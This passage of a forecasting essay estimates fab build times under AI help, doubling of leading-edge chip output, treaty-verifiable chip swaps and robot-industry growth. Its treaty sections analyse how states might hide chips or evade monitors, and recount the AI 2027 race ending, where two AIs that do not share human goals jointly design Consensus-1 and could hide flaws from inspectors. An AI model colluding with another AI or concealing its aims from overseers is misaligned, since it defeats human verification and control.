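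| **Total** | **31** | **≈ 25** | **≈ 12** |

Packaging and testing the chips would add a few weeks. The estimates in the large-help column hold only if the government waives almost every waiting period and TSMC or a company like it opens its process to the AI.

Both columns also assume that EUV machines are there when the crews need them. For a single fab this is easier than it sounds. A fab that starts 20,000 3-nanometre wafers a month, each with 20 EUV layers, needs

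20,000 × 12 × 20 / 590,000 ≈ 8 machines,

and ASML plans to make about seven a month in 2027. A rich enough buyer could pay other chipmakers to give up their places in the queue. The world would gain less than the buyer, since somebody else's fab would then stand empty.

If nobody gives up a place, ASML and Zeiss have to expand first. The earlier example allowed 18 months for new mirror capacity, six for the mirrors and four for assembly, a total of 28. Delivery comes on top. According to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer who deploys AI in one of Samsung's American fabs, a machine takes four to five months to assemble and seven to nine if setting it up in the fab is included, so four more months seems a fair allowance. The new fab still has to qualify its process and run its first wafers after the machine arrives. With little help this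 gives

28 / 1.4 + 4 / 1.2 + 2.7 + 3.3 ≈ 29 months,

and with large help

28 / 3 + 4 / 3 + 1.3 + 1.3 ≈ 13 months.

Waiting for new machines therefore adds about five months in one case and two in the other. The 18 months for mirror capacity is the least certain number in the sum. If Zeiss needed three years, the totals would rise to 42 and 19 months, and construction speed would hardly matter.

The opposite case is a builder who has spare machines and an empty cleanroom, perhaps in an older fab bought from another company. The only remaining steps are installation, qualification and the first wafers, which together take about nine months with little help and five with a lot of help. Very few such buildings exist in 2026.

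### A supply chain without ASML

An AI developer might want its own supply chain because ASML refuses to sell, or because it hopes for a machine that is easier to mass-produce. The table applies a speed-up factor of three, the high value for precision machinery, to every step.

| Step | Months without AI | Three times faster | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and a working prototype | 36 | 12 | Assumption |
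| Making the machine reliable enough for mass production | 60 | 20 | Low end of ASML's five to seven years |
| Setting up production and building the first batch | 12 | 4 | Assumption |
| Delivery and installation | 4 | 1.3 | As above |
| Developing a process around the new machine | 18 | 6 | Middle of the one to two years in the Samsung engineer's essay |
| First production wafers pass through | 4 | 1.3 | Common industry range |
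| **Total** | **134** | **≈ 45** | Sum |

Building the fab takes much less time than this, so it is no longer on the critical path. Engineers could begin developing the process on a prototype, which might save up to six months. Even so, a threefold speedup from AI would not make the new route faster than an ordinary fab. The work would have to go more than five times as fast as it would with human engineers to beat the little-help case, and more than 11 times as fast to beat the large-help case. *Considerations on Transformative AI and Explosive Growth* argues that specialised hardware makes it hard to redeploy equipment or switch to a new technology quickly, which is a reason to doubt such speedups. For example, mirror-polishing machines would be of little use to a company that wants to print chips with X-rays.

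A less drastic plan is to outbid ASML for its suppliers' parts. Some forecasters think a company with superintelligence could then have its own EUV machines in under six months. Others expect a delay of many months, since ASML equipped its factories with many years of its suppliers' output, and much of what it knows may exist only on offline computers or in employees' heads. Both could be right, depending on where the mirrors come from. If the company gets mirrors that Zeiss would otherwise have made for ASML, then mirrors, assembly and delivery take 14 months at today's speed, or about five at three times the speed. Extra mirrors need extra capacity, which raises the total to 32 months at today's speed, or about 11 at three times the speed. Six months is therefore believable for machines that ASML would otherwise have built, but much less so for additional ones.

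AI systems might also skip lithography. In the scenario supporters describe, they first work out the theory of tiny self-copying machines, then hire thousands of biology and physics laboratories to run the few essential experiments in parallel, all in less than three months. Some forecasters put the chance of this above 5% but below 50%, mainly because nuclear weapons and mobile phones would have sounded just as absurd a few decades before they existed. Those examples are a reason to assign more than zero, but they don't help much in choosing between 5% and 40%. Someone who gave the idea a 10% chance could still keep a median of 18 months for a new fab almost unchanged.

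### Which inputs matter most

The stages of an ordinary fab follow one another, so a change to one speed-up factor saves the same number of months whatever the other factors are. Moving each factor from its low to its high value has these effects:

| Factor | From | To | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and tool installation | 1.2 | 2 | 5.7 |
| Permits | 1 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Passing wafers through the fab | 1.2 | 3 | 2.0 |
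| Process qualification | 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Design | 5 | 50 | 0.4 |

An argument about whether AI will design fabs five or fifty times faster is an argument about eleven days.

Changes in the circumstances of the project can matter more than any of the factors.

| Change | Little help | Large help |
|---|---|---|
| Build in the United States instead of Taiwan | +16 months | +2 months |
| Introduce a new process instead of copying one | +9 months | +5 months |
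| Wait for ASML and Zeiss to expand | +5 months | +2 months |
| Start with an empty cleanroom | −15 months | −7 months |

The American figures split the slow schedule in a similar way, with four months for design, ten for permits, eight for remaining tool installation and seven for qualification. The total is 40 months with little help and 13 with large help. A country that is bad at building fabs has the most to gain from superhuman AI, provided its government waives the permits and its builders learn to work at Taiwan's pace. If American permits still took ten months, the total with large help would be 22 months instead of 13.

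The new-process line assumes 18 months of qualification instead of four. This difference explains part of the disagreement between people who know the industry and people who don't. Leading-edge engineers spend much of their careers introducing new processes, so they tend to expect experiments in fabs to take years. Someone planning a crash programme would instead copy the process that already works.

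### Twice today's leading-edge output

The first wafers from one fab would barely change the world's chip supply. Doubling leading-edge output would depend mainly on better yields in existing fabs and more EUV machines. If output is proportional to the number of machines, and existing fabs become g times as productive, then doubling output requires the stock of machines to grow from 300 to 600 / g.

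The calculation below assumes that ASML delivers 85 machines a year until its extra capacity is ready, and 85 times the speed-up factor after that. It also assumes that chipmakers have room for the machines, first in fabs already under construction and later in new ones.

| Step | Little help | Large help |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in existing fabs, g | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Extra machines needed | 500 − 300 = 200 | 353 − 300 = 53 |
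| Month in which ASML's extra capacity is ready | 28 / 1.4 = 20 | 28 / 3 ≈ 9 |
| Deliveries a year after that | 85 × 1.4 = 119 | 85 × 3 = 255 |
| Month in which the last extra machine leaves ASML | 26 | 7 |
| Delivery, qualification and first wafers | 9 months | 4 months |
| **Output has doubled** | **Month 35** | **Month 11** |

In the large-help case, a year is more realistic than 11 months, because existing fabs need about a year to become 1.7 times as productive. A separate supply chain would deliver its first wafers in month 45 and then need time to build hundreds of machines. If that took a year, the new chain would double output in month 57, but existing suppliers would probably have doubled it by then.

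The estimate depends more on output gains from existing fabs than on anything else. Without any gains, doubling output would take 45 months with little help and 24 months with a lot of help. If existing fabs reached the theoretical limit of 2.2 times today's output, doubling would require no new machines.

The second doubling can't come from cutting defects alone, since a fab can't have fewer than zero. With large help, output would reach four times its starting level in month 29 if ASML tripled its deliveries, but only in month 61 if ASML stayed at 85 machines a year. The additional AI processors would also need more memory, which would require new memory fabs.

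### What forecasters have published

Figures for chip factories after an intelligence explosion are rare, but the Samsung engineer gives one. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, discussed robot factories in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) covers factories in general. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt's *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025) estimates a ceiling without assuming an intelligence explosion.

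| Source | Starts from | Ends at | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* | AI that does all office work at ten times human speed | Growth of advanced chip production over two to three years | 16.8–18.2% a year instead of 14% |
| Kokotajlo, to 80,000 Hours | Superintelligence | Mass production of robots | About a year |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | Robots and AI replace all human labour | A large factory building is finished | 3–6 months |
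| Negele and colleagues | The present | Total computing capacity from AI chips by 2034 | Unlikely to exceed 10³⁶ operations |

The Samsung engineer's estimate is the most pessimistic. At 14% growth a year, production doubles in 63 months. If that growth rate improves by 20–30%, production doubles in 50 to 54 months, still much later than month 35 in the little-help case. The engineer is 70–80% confident about what the bottlenecks are, but calls the 20–30% improvement a guess.

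The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The engineer's AI works ten times as fast as people but isn't necessarily better than the best of them. The 14% is a capacity forecast from the industry association SEMI, so it leaves out the extra working chips that better yield would add. The time window matters too. New fabs could hardly affect growth over two to three years, because even in the little-help case, a fab begun on the first day finishes no wafers until month 25.

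The rest is a real disagreement, mostly about ASML and yield. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. In the large-help case, it reaches 255. On yield, the essay points out that a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, that sensors may miss the signal an AI would need, and that some faults appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day. These are good reasons to doubt that a new process could be qualified three times as fast, but they matter less when a company copies a process whose faults it has already found.

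The essay also argues that humanoid robots might add less than 1% to a leading-edge fab's output, because machines already do nearly everything there except maintenance and repair. That seems right for running a fab, but building one still takes tens of millions of hours of labour, and robots could help much more with that.

In the interview, Kokotajlo explains his guess of a fivefold speed-up over wartime industry. He argues that the best industrial managers are far better than very good ones, which suggests that people are nowhere near the limit of this skill. If Elon Musk builds things twice as fast as other leading industrialists, superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. Together these give a factor of four, which is close to five.

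The weak point is that a wide spread of ability among managers can be used to estimate how much time good management saves, but not how much waiting would remain if management were perfect. Dividing the Taiwanese schedule by five gives six months to the first wafers, half as long as in the large-help case. Construction would have to take less than three months, and a wafer would have to leave the fab in under four weeks, although it now spends about five weeks inside machines. Kokotajlo doesn't claim this speedup for fabs. Asked how much lobbying, regulation and slow adoption would delay things, he answered "Enormously", and said that this is why the process takes a whole year in the scenario.

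Binder's three to six months covers only the structure, so it is closer to the other forecasts than it first looks. The large-help case allows almost the same time for the structure, 6.5 months. Tesla's Shanghai car factory took 168 days without superhuman AI, though most factories take one to two years. Binder notes that specialised equipment can take over a year to arrive, but his summary calculation uses an average of one month for all equipment. That average is reasonable for an economy made mostly of machinery, metal and concrete, but one month is much too short for an EUV machine.

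For this reason some people think leading-edge chips would be the main brake on doubling the world's physical capital. One answer is that chips are a small part of that capital, so an economy can make up for long lead times by spending heavily and starting to build early. Data centres account for only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. But more spending doesn't always speed up an industry with one supplier of its key machine, and the shortage might appear only after several doublings. Suppose everything else doubled every year, as in the rough estimate Binder discusses in Forethought's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*. If leading-edge output took 35 months to double, the rest of the economy would be 7.5 times its original size by then, with about a quarter as many new chips for each unit of other capital. In the large-help case chips would keep up, at least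 at first.

The ceiling from Negele and colleagues turns out to be far too high to matter in the first few years. A gigawatt of Rubin processors running without pause for a year performs about

500,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ operations.

Reaching 10³⁶ would take around 13 million gigawatts for a year, more than 25,000 times the electricity the United States now uses. The bottleneck they identify, a shortage of skilled people, is more interesting. The Samsung engineer thinks technicians are quick to train and that AI could make their training quicker. Superhuman AI would almost immediately relieve a shortage of engineers whose work is mainly thinking, but it would be slower to relieve a shortage of the few hundred people who polish and coat Zeiss's mirrors.

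80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year, while SEMI expects advanced capacity to grow by 14%. These figures are compatible, but AI chip production can outpace capacity only while manufacturers divert wafers from other products. The article also explains why money would not be the constraint after an explosion. A chip that costs $2 an hour to run could earn $20 or even $200 by doing a professional's work, which would draw trillions of dollars into chip production.

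### Whether it is worth building fabs before a fast explosion

A common argument against making chip factories a national priority in the AI race is that they would come too late. If an intelligence explosion happens within a few years, it will run on chips from existing fabs, because a fab begun now won't open in time. If AI progresses gradually instead, the benefits will go to the countries that use AI best, wherever the chips come from.

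The argument is sound for the explosion itself but weaker for the period just afterwards, when a half-finished fab might be very valuable. Suppose a company begins an American fab 24 months before superhuman AI arrives. When the AI arrives, the company has finished 14 months of design and permits and ten months of construction. If AI helps only a little, the rest takes 23 months, compared with 40 for a fab begun the day the AI arrives. If AI helps a lot, the rest takes ten months, compared with 13. The two-year head start therefore finishes the fab 17 months sooner in the first case and less than four months sooner in the second.

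Fab policy therefore still matters after a fast explosion unless AI is also very good at speeding up construction and governments let it. Existing fabs are worth much more if a country is cut off from ASML and has to develop its own supply chain, because building new fabs would then take nearly four years. The cheapest preparation may be to build an empty cleanroom with its permits and power connection in place, which saves seven to 15 months and doesn't require anyone to guess which machines will be best.

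One objection to the second half of the argument, about gradual progress, is that a country with ten times as many chips as its rival can run ten times as many AI workers, even if both have equally good models. This objection also applies after a fast explosion. Restrictions on chip sales also start to affect a country's AI models sooner than restrictions on chipmaking machines do, perhaps after about two years rather than about five.

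## Replacing the world's AI chips with treaty-compliant ones

If rival powers agreed to replace all their AI chips with ones that both sides could check, the swap would take about 17 months with a lot of help from superhuman AI and almost three years with a little. Fitting monitoring equipment to the chips they already own would take roughly half as long. Both estimates use the same low and high speed-up factors as the estimates for new fabs, and both depend heavily on how many AI chips are already installed.

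### What the hardware has to do

Two governments with superhuman AI might both want limits on new weapons or on more capable AI, but neither would have much reason to believe the other's promises. A government can copy or alter an AI model in minutes and hide it almost anywhere. Chips are easier to watch, because few companies make them and large numbers of them need big buildings and a lot of electricity. A treaty-compliant chip is built or modified so that other parties to an agreement can check or limit what its owner uses it for.

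The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. For AI, that could mean confirming how much computing power a training run used, which safety tests a developer ran, or how people use the finished model.

Some of these facts are simple enough for the hardware to report. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that report where they are and how many others they are connected to, and that enforce a limit on the size of the group. A chip's location can be checked by timing its reply to a signal, a method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes. No signal travels faster than light, so

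distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2.

A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, but a slower reply doesn't prove that it is farther, since the owner could have delayed the reply.

The hardware must also show whether anyone has tampered with it. Engineers can use seals that break visibly, secret signing keys, or the tiny random differences that identify each chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses such measures only alongside other defences, which is sensible when the opponent is a state with superhuman AI.

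Trust is the hardest requirement, because each side must believe readings from equipment that the other side may have built. The same design doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. It puts the security-critical work on very simple devices that are easier to protect, and leaves the heavy computing to separate machines. Inspectors also need random samples that neither side can rig. In a coin-flip protocol, each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

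### Monitoring the chips that already exist

Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. That would show where the chips are but not what they are used for.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) relies on this kind of tracking. The treaty text, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research while leaving today's safe applications available. Countries would introduce the agreement in stages, and the text describes several ways to find existing chips. None of this requires new fabs or replacement chips, so governments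 could begin long before they could finish replacing the existing chips.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a similar route in more detail. Its recommended path, Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction, and five of its authors put the chance of it happening at between 3% and 15%, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*

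Under Plan A, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them all to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, calls these data centres "whitesites" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He says that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare and that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

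The scenario itself is slightly more optimistic, with each side confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. In Hamamoto's account, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their purchases first. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 processor, about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They cannot locate about 1% of the chips from sales records. Satellite images reveal half of those, and the governments offer money and an amnesty for the rest.

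Once the chips are in known places, the monitors have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. One way is to limit how fast racks of processors can exchange data. Answering users' questions needs little data, but ordinary training needs racks to share updates that can be as large as the model. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, an update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take

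10¹² / 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. Developers already know how to train with smaller and rarer updates, so the limit would slow secret training down without stopping it. A rough calculation with one current method gives a slowdown of only about tenfold.

Inspectors can also repeat some of the work. Optical splitters copy the traffic on a data centre's cables, and a separate computer recalculates a random sample to see whether the approved model produces the same output. Suppose this computer has 1% of the data centre's capacity and needs ten times as much computing for each calculation. It can then check one calculation in 1,000, and an owner who slips in n forbidden ones escapes detection with probability

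(1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

The owner's chance of not being caught is 37% for 1,000 forbidden calculations and less than 1% for 5,000. The owner therefore can't do much secret work without being caught, if the inspectors can recognise a forbidden calculation and the cables carry all the traffic.

As of late 2026, this equipment is at the demonstration stage. The hardware engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps and recalculation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 processors, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) estimates that a small team could develop a demonstration tap in a few months, using cheap parts. Other pieces are less advanced. Regularly wiping a rack's memory would prevent it from building up secret training results, but one early test took about 24 hours and left more than 100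 terabytes unwiped. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that countries could verify data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need the monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified, where they could run checks on private information.

We can estimate the time to fit monitors everywhere from Alexander's figure of one to two years. Dividing the midpoint, 18 months, by the speed-up factors for rounds of experiments gives a development time of 18 / 1.5 = 12 months with little AI help and 18 / 3 = 6 months with large help. Suppose the world then has 75 million H100-equivalents, with about 200 in each rack. If 1,500 crews each fitted and tested two racks a day, they would finish all 375,000 racks in 125 days, or about four months. AI guidance that doubled their speed would cut this to two months. The total would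 be about 16 months with little help and eight with large help. The crew numbers are assumptions. Racks made during the development period could have monitors added at the factory.

Development takes most of the time, and governments could finish it before any treaty exists. If tested devices were already in production when governments signed, fitting them would take only two to four months.

### New chips from existing fabs

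Monitors added to old hardware leave gaps that an owner might exploit. New chips could have limits built in, but how long that takes depends on which part of the design engineers change. Changes to firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, take a month or two. Adding a small security processor to the circuit board can take a few months. Changing the main processor takes more than two years, so a change begun in 2026 could reach Nvidia's products no earlier than its Feynman generation, due in 2028. Some researchers estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years, including certification and installation across whole clusters.

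The fabs then have to make enough chips to replace the old ones. Let S be the installed base, F the current yearly output of computing power and g the continuous growth rate of that output. After t years, the fabs have produced

F × (eᵍᵗ − 1) / g.

Setting this equal to S gives the replacement time:

t = ln(1 + gS/F) / g.

China in *AI 2027* provides an example. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that it would have 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, up from 1.5 million a year earlier. The base is therefore twice the last year's additions. If output doubles every year, g = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and replacement takes

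ln(1 + 0.69 × 2) / 0.69 ≈ 1.25 years,

or 15 months. If output stays level, it takes 24 months.

The 15 months is slightly too long, because output at the end of a year of rapid growth is higher than the average for that year. If output has grown at the same rate g for a long time, everything produced so far adds up to S = F/g. The formula then becomes

t = ln 2 / g,

which is exactly one doubling time. In the Chinese example that would be 12 months. The reason is simple: when output grows steadily, each doubling period produces as much as all the earlier periods together. A fast build-up before the treaty therefore does not make replacement slower if output continues to grow at the same rate. It makes replacement slower if growth stops when the treaty begins, as it might if the industry had grown mainly by taking wafers from phones and computers.

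Of the 1.5 million H100-equivalents that China added, only 800,000 came from Huawei, and the rest were smuggled or legally imported. If China had to rely on its own production, replacement would take 22 months even with output doubling every year. In *AI 2027* the two sides plan to finish at about the same time, so the faster side would have to wait for the slower one or supply it with chips.

### The calculation with current figures

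We don't have a precise count of the world's AI chips, so our estimate for mid-2027 combines a scenario forecast with production estimates.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, mid-2026 | 3 million / 0.12 = 25 million H100-equivalents | Forecast in *AI 2027*, where China has 12% of the total |
| Growth over the next year | 3 times | CNAS's growth rate for AI chip output, applied to the stock |
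| **Installed base S, mid-2027** | **75 million** | Calculation |
| One gigawatt of Rubin processors | 500,000 × 5 = 2.5 million | Patel's speed estimate and an assumed two kilowatts each |
| **Yearly output F, 2027** | **23 × 2.5 million ≈ 58 million** | Nvidia's estimated share of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines |
| **S/F** | **≈ 1.3 years** | Calculation |

Output is probably somewhat higher, because F excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon make on the same lines. If those lines made only AI chips, they could supply 33 gigawatts a year, and S/F would fall to 0.9 years.

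With S/F at 1.3 years, the growth rate makes a modest difference:

| Growth in output | Months to replace the base |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Doubles in 35 months, as with little help | 14 |
| Doubles in 12 months, as with large help | 11 |
| Triples every year | 10 |

Even if output did not grow, the fabs could replace the world's AI chips in 16 months, because most of the world's AI computing power was built recently. Replacement would take five years only if output fell or most of it went elsewhere. Splitting output equally between replacement and expansion would raise the large-help figure from 11 months to 18.

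The full schedule must also include time for design, review and installation. During that time, fabs keep making ordinary chips. The table assumes that owners install these chips, which will then need replacing too.

| Step | Little help | Large help |
|---|---|---|
| Change the processor design | 24 / 5 = 4.8 | 24 / 50 = 0.5 |
| The other side reviews and tests it | 6 / 1.5 = 4.0 | 6 / 3 = 2.0 |
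| Make masks, then process and package the first wafers | 6 / 1.2 = 5.0 | 6 / 3 = 2.0 |
| Produce enough chips | 19.6 | 11.3 |
| Inspect and install the last ones | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total months** | **≈ 35** | **≈ 17** |

The six months for review and the time for the last step are assumptions. If governments banned owners from installing ordinary chips from the day they signed the treaty, the totals would fall to 26 and 15 months. But in the little-help case, the fabs would meanwhile have made 76 million H100-equivalents that nobody could use, which equals the original stock. Governments would more likely let owners install those chips with monitors attached.

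Monitoring chips would also cost less than replacing them. Hamamoto's prices imply about $6,400 per H100-equivalent in Plan A's 2029, so replacing 75 million would cost about $480 billion. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by "a few percent". He also says the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 3% increase in about a month.

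### New fabs under joint inspection

If the two sides didn't trust existing fabs, or wanted production on neutral ground, they could build a new fab. Inspectors could watch the construction from the start and check each machine as it arrived. The first wafers would take 12 to 25 months, as for any new fab.

A fab making 20,000 wafers a month would supply about 4.4 gigawatts of chips a year, or 11 million H100-equivalents, assuming 55,000 3-nanometre wafers per gigawatt. Replacing 75 million H100-equivalents within a year would take seven such fabs. They would need about 56 EUV machines, two-thirds of ASML's planned output for 2027, and making the memory chips would require additional machines. Including one to three months of ramp-up and a year of full production, this route would take about 25 months with a lot of help and 40 months with little, even if nobody adds to the stock of old chips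 in the meantime.

Inspecting existing fabs would be much quicker but wouldn't remove every doubt. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey of ways to detect sabotage in chip design and production, finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends using several layers of checks, applying the strictest to the most critical chips, and having neutral organisations carry them out.

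A mixed approach might avoid most of the delay. Existing fabs could keep making the main processors, while a small, jointly inspected fab made simple security chips with an older process. Older processes don't need EUV machines, and inspectors can examine a simple chip far more thoroughly than a processor with billions of transistors. The security chip could go on the circuit board or into the package, so the main processor would not need to be redesigned. A separate chip would give weaker control than a limit inside the processor, but it could be introduced sooner.

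### How AI 2027 depicts the swap

Both endings of *AI 2027* include a hardware deal. In the slowdown ending, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate in July 2028. They agree to jointly design a new AI whose overriding aim is to enforce the treaty, and hardware that can run only that AI. By August, fabs are switching to tamper-evident chips. In the scenario, replacing all the chips will take "several months", and by October the new chips are a significant minority of the total.

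Those dates are difficult to match. With large help, the first treaty chips would be ready 4.5 months after design began, and three months of production would then replace about 20% of existing chips. The new chips would become a significant minority around the eighth month, not the third. Replacing every chip within six months of production would require more than twice the yearly output, relative to the stock, assumed in the estimate above. The scenario's new factories and robots might make that possible, and the AIs might have saved time by designing the chips before the deal. But "several months" is better read as the time needed to replace the most important chips, not all of them.

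In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the deal comes in 2029, after a military build-up. America and China ceremoniously replace their chips under international monitoring. The new AI, Consensus-1, serves a compromise between the two AIs that designed it, neither of which shares human goals, although its supposed goal is for both countries to flourish. The hardware works as its designers intended, but the inspectors cannot discover what that intent was.

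### Whether part of the swap is enough

*AI 2027* argues that a treaty can bind a country long before the last chip is replaced. If a country breaks the agreement when the swap is 30% complete, it has to fight all of its opponent's infrastructure and the 30% of its own that runs treaty-abiding AI. Once a supermajority of chips on both sides run the new AI, a country would have to win a civil war before it could attack the other. With large help, fabs could replace two-thirds of the chips by about 13 months after design began, and the rest four months later.

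The argument works well for equal rivals but less well when one is much stronger. Suppose that military power is proportional to computing power, which is crude but useful here. Let the defector start with k times its rival's computing power, and let p be the share that both have replaced. The defector keeps k(1 − p) and faces 1 + kp, so it is outmatched once

p > (k − 1) / (2k).

For equal rivals, k = 1, and any replacement is enough. But in *AI 2027* the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China had 12% in mid-2026, so k is nearly 6. If 30% of its chips were replaced, America would keep 49 units of computing power and face 33, made up of the 21 replaced units and China's 12. It would stay ahead until 41% of the chips had been replaced. Replacing that many takes between five and six months of production with large help.

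The order of replacement can change this result. Both sides could begin with the chips that run weapons, factories and AI research, as *AI 2027* suggests, so that replacing a small share of the total would have a large effect. But these are the chips that each military would least want to give up first. Some would also be hard to reach. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that about 20% of the world's AI computing power is in American chips that are scattered among small clusters, used for critical applications or otherwise hard to gather.

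### Hidden chips, hidden flaws and a strike midway

Chips that inspectors never find are a bigger problem after an intelligence explosion than before one. The world in Plan A has about 280 million H100-equivalents, so hiding 1.5% of them would mean hiding 4.2 million. That is more than all of China has in mid-2026 in the *AI 2027* scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, because progress depends so much on computing power.

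That calculation fits a treaty signed before superhuman AI exists. Once it does, a cheater could copy an existing superhuman AI onto the hidden chips on the first day instead of having to develop one. *AI 2027* replies that the treaty-abiding AI on each side would hunt down secret data centres in its own country, making cheating risky once most of the infrastructure had been replaced. In the early months, though, there would be few such AIs to search.

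Flaws in the new chips are harder to find than missing chips. If a manufacturer sabotages a random fraction q of the chips, inspectors who take apart n of them and recognise any flaw they see will miss the sabotage with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1%, a sample of 300 leaves a 5% chance of missing it. Sampling more chips doesn't help if the flaw is part of the design, because every chip then has it and inspectors must understand the design well enough to recognise it. Human inspectors probably couldn't find a weakness that a superhuman AI had hidden in a leading-edge processor. Each country would have to rely on its own AI to check the design, which offers little protection if the two AIs are working together, as they are in the race ending.

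The last objection is that the swap could cause the war it is meant to prevent. A country with a large lead would lose some of its advantage each month, so if it intended to strike, it would have reason to do so early. The fabs would also be targets, since TSMC makes most leading-edge processors and an attack on its plants in Taiwan would stop the replacement for both sides. A quick swap would shorten the period of danger, and monitors on the old chips could reduce the risk further by giving warning if either side began to prepare for war.

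To discourage either country from breaking the deal, Plan A proposes that each build new data centres where the other could seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips there to stop the other from taking them. The prospect of losing those chips might deter open cheating, but destroying them would be far too drastic a response to the late deliveries and faulty monitors that would be common in a swap lasting a year or more. Each side would also need a way to find out whether a missed deadline was an accident before deciding that the other had cheated.

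## How fast a robot-run industry could double

If robots did all the physical work, industry could double about once a year with today's production methods. The first doubling would probably take four or five years, because the present economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. Better technology could later shorten each doubling to months or even weeks. These estimates start when machines can replace every human worker, which may be well after the first superhuman AI.

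### What has to reproduce

A robot can't build another robot without a factory that buys motors, steel and electricity, and the suppliers of those need machine tools, mines and power stations. Forethought therefore imagines a whole set of factories, in which machines make parts for other machines until the set has produced a second set. Many of the first robots may be humanoid, because most existing equipment suits human bodies, but later ones could take any shape.

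As long as some jobs need people, the number of people limits growth, and using AI to direct them better gives only a one-off gain. That limit disappears once robots do every job.

At a continuous growth rate of g per year, an economy doubles in ln 2 / g years, or about 0.69 / g. That is about 23 years at 3% growth and one year at 69%. Small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in size. Over ten years, an economy that doubles every year grows about 1,000-fold, while one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold.

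### Estimates from money and weight

The simplest method asks how long factories take to produce their own value. Forethought reports that American manufacturers owned $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value that year. (The note prints billions, which must be a slip, since Binder puts the country's fixed assets at about $50 trillion. The ratio is the same either way.) If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturers would replace their whole stock in

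5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

This division treats the new machines as idle until the stock has doubled. If they start work at once, the stock grows at 48% a year and doubles in 1.4 years. Assuming 8% of machines wear out each year, the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their two-year estimate in both directions. It ignores the cost of human labour, which is very roughly half the cost of making physical capital, but automated factories could run day and night. They also expect superhuman management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings them to a year or less. Most of the reduction comes from the management factor, which is a judgement. The method also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers, though these would have to double too.

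The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so a robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

That is too fast, because today's price includes only a small charge for the factory. A manufacturer normally spreads the cost of a factory over many years, but an industry that doubles every year must pay for new factories out of one year's output. Suppose that r thousand dollars of the price pays for factories that last ten years. The payback time T, in years, must then satisfy

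T = (100 − r + r × 10 / T) / 240.

T is 1.1 years if factories account for $20,000 of the price, and two years if they account for all of it. Forethought's own correction, which also allows for the extra cost of building in a hurry, gives one to two years. Forethought then lowers this to about a year or less, because half of a robot's cost may be human mental work that AI would do almost for free. It is right to trust this method less than the first, because the price of a robot is so uncertain. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that does $260,000 of work a year, which would pay for itself in six weeks.

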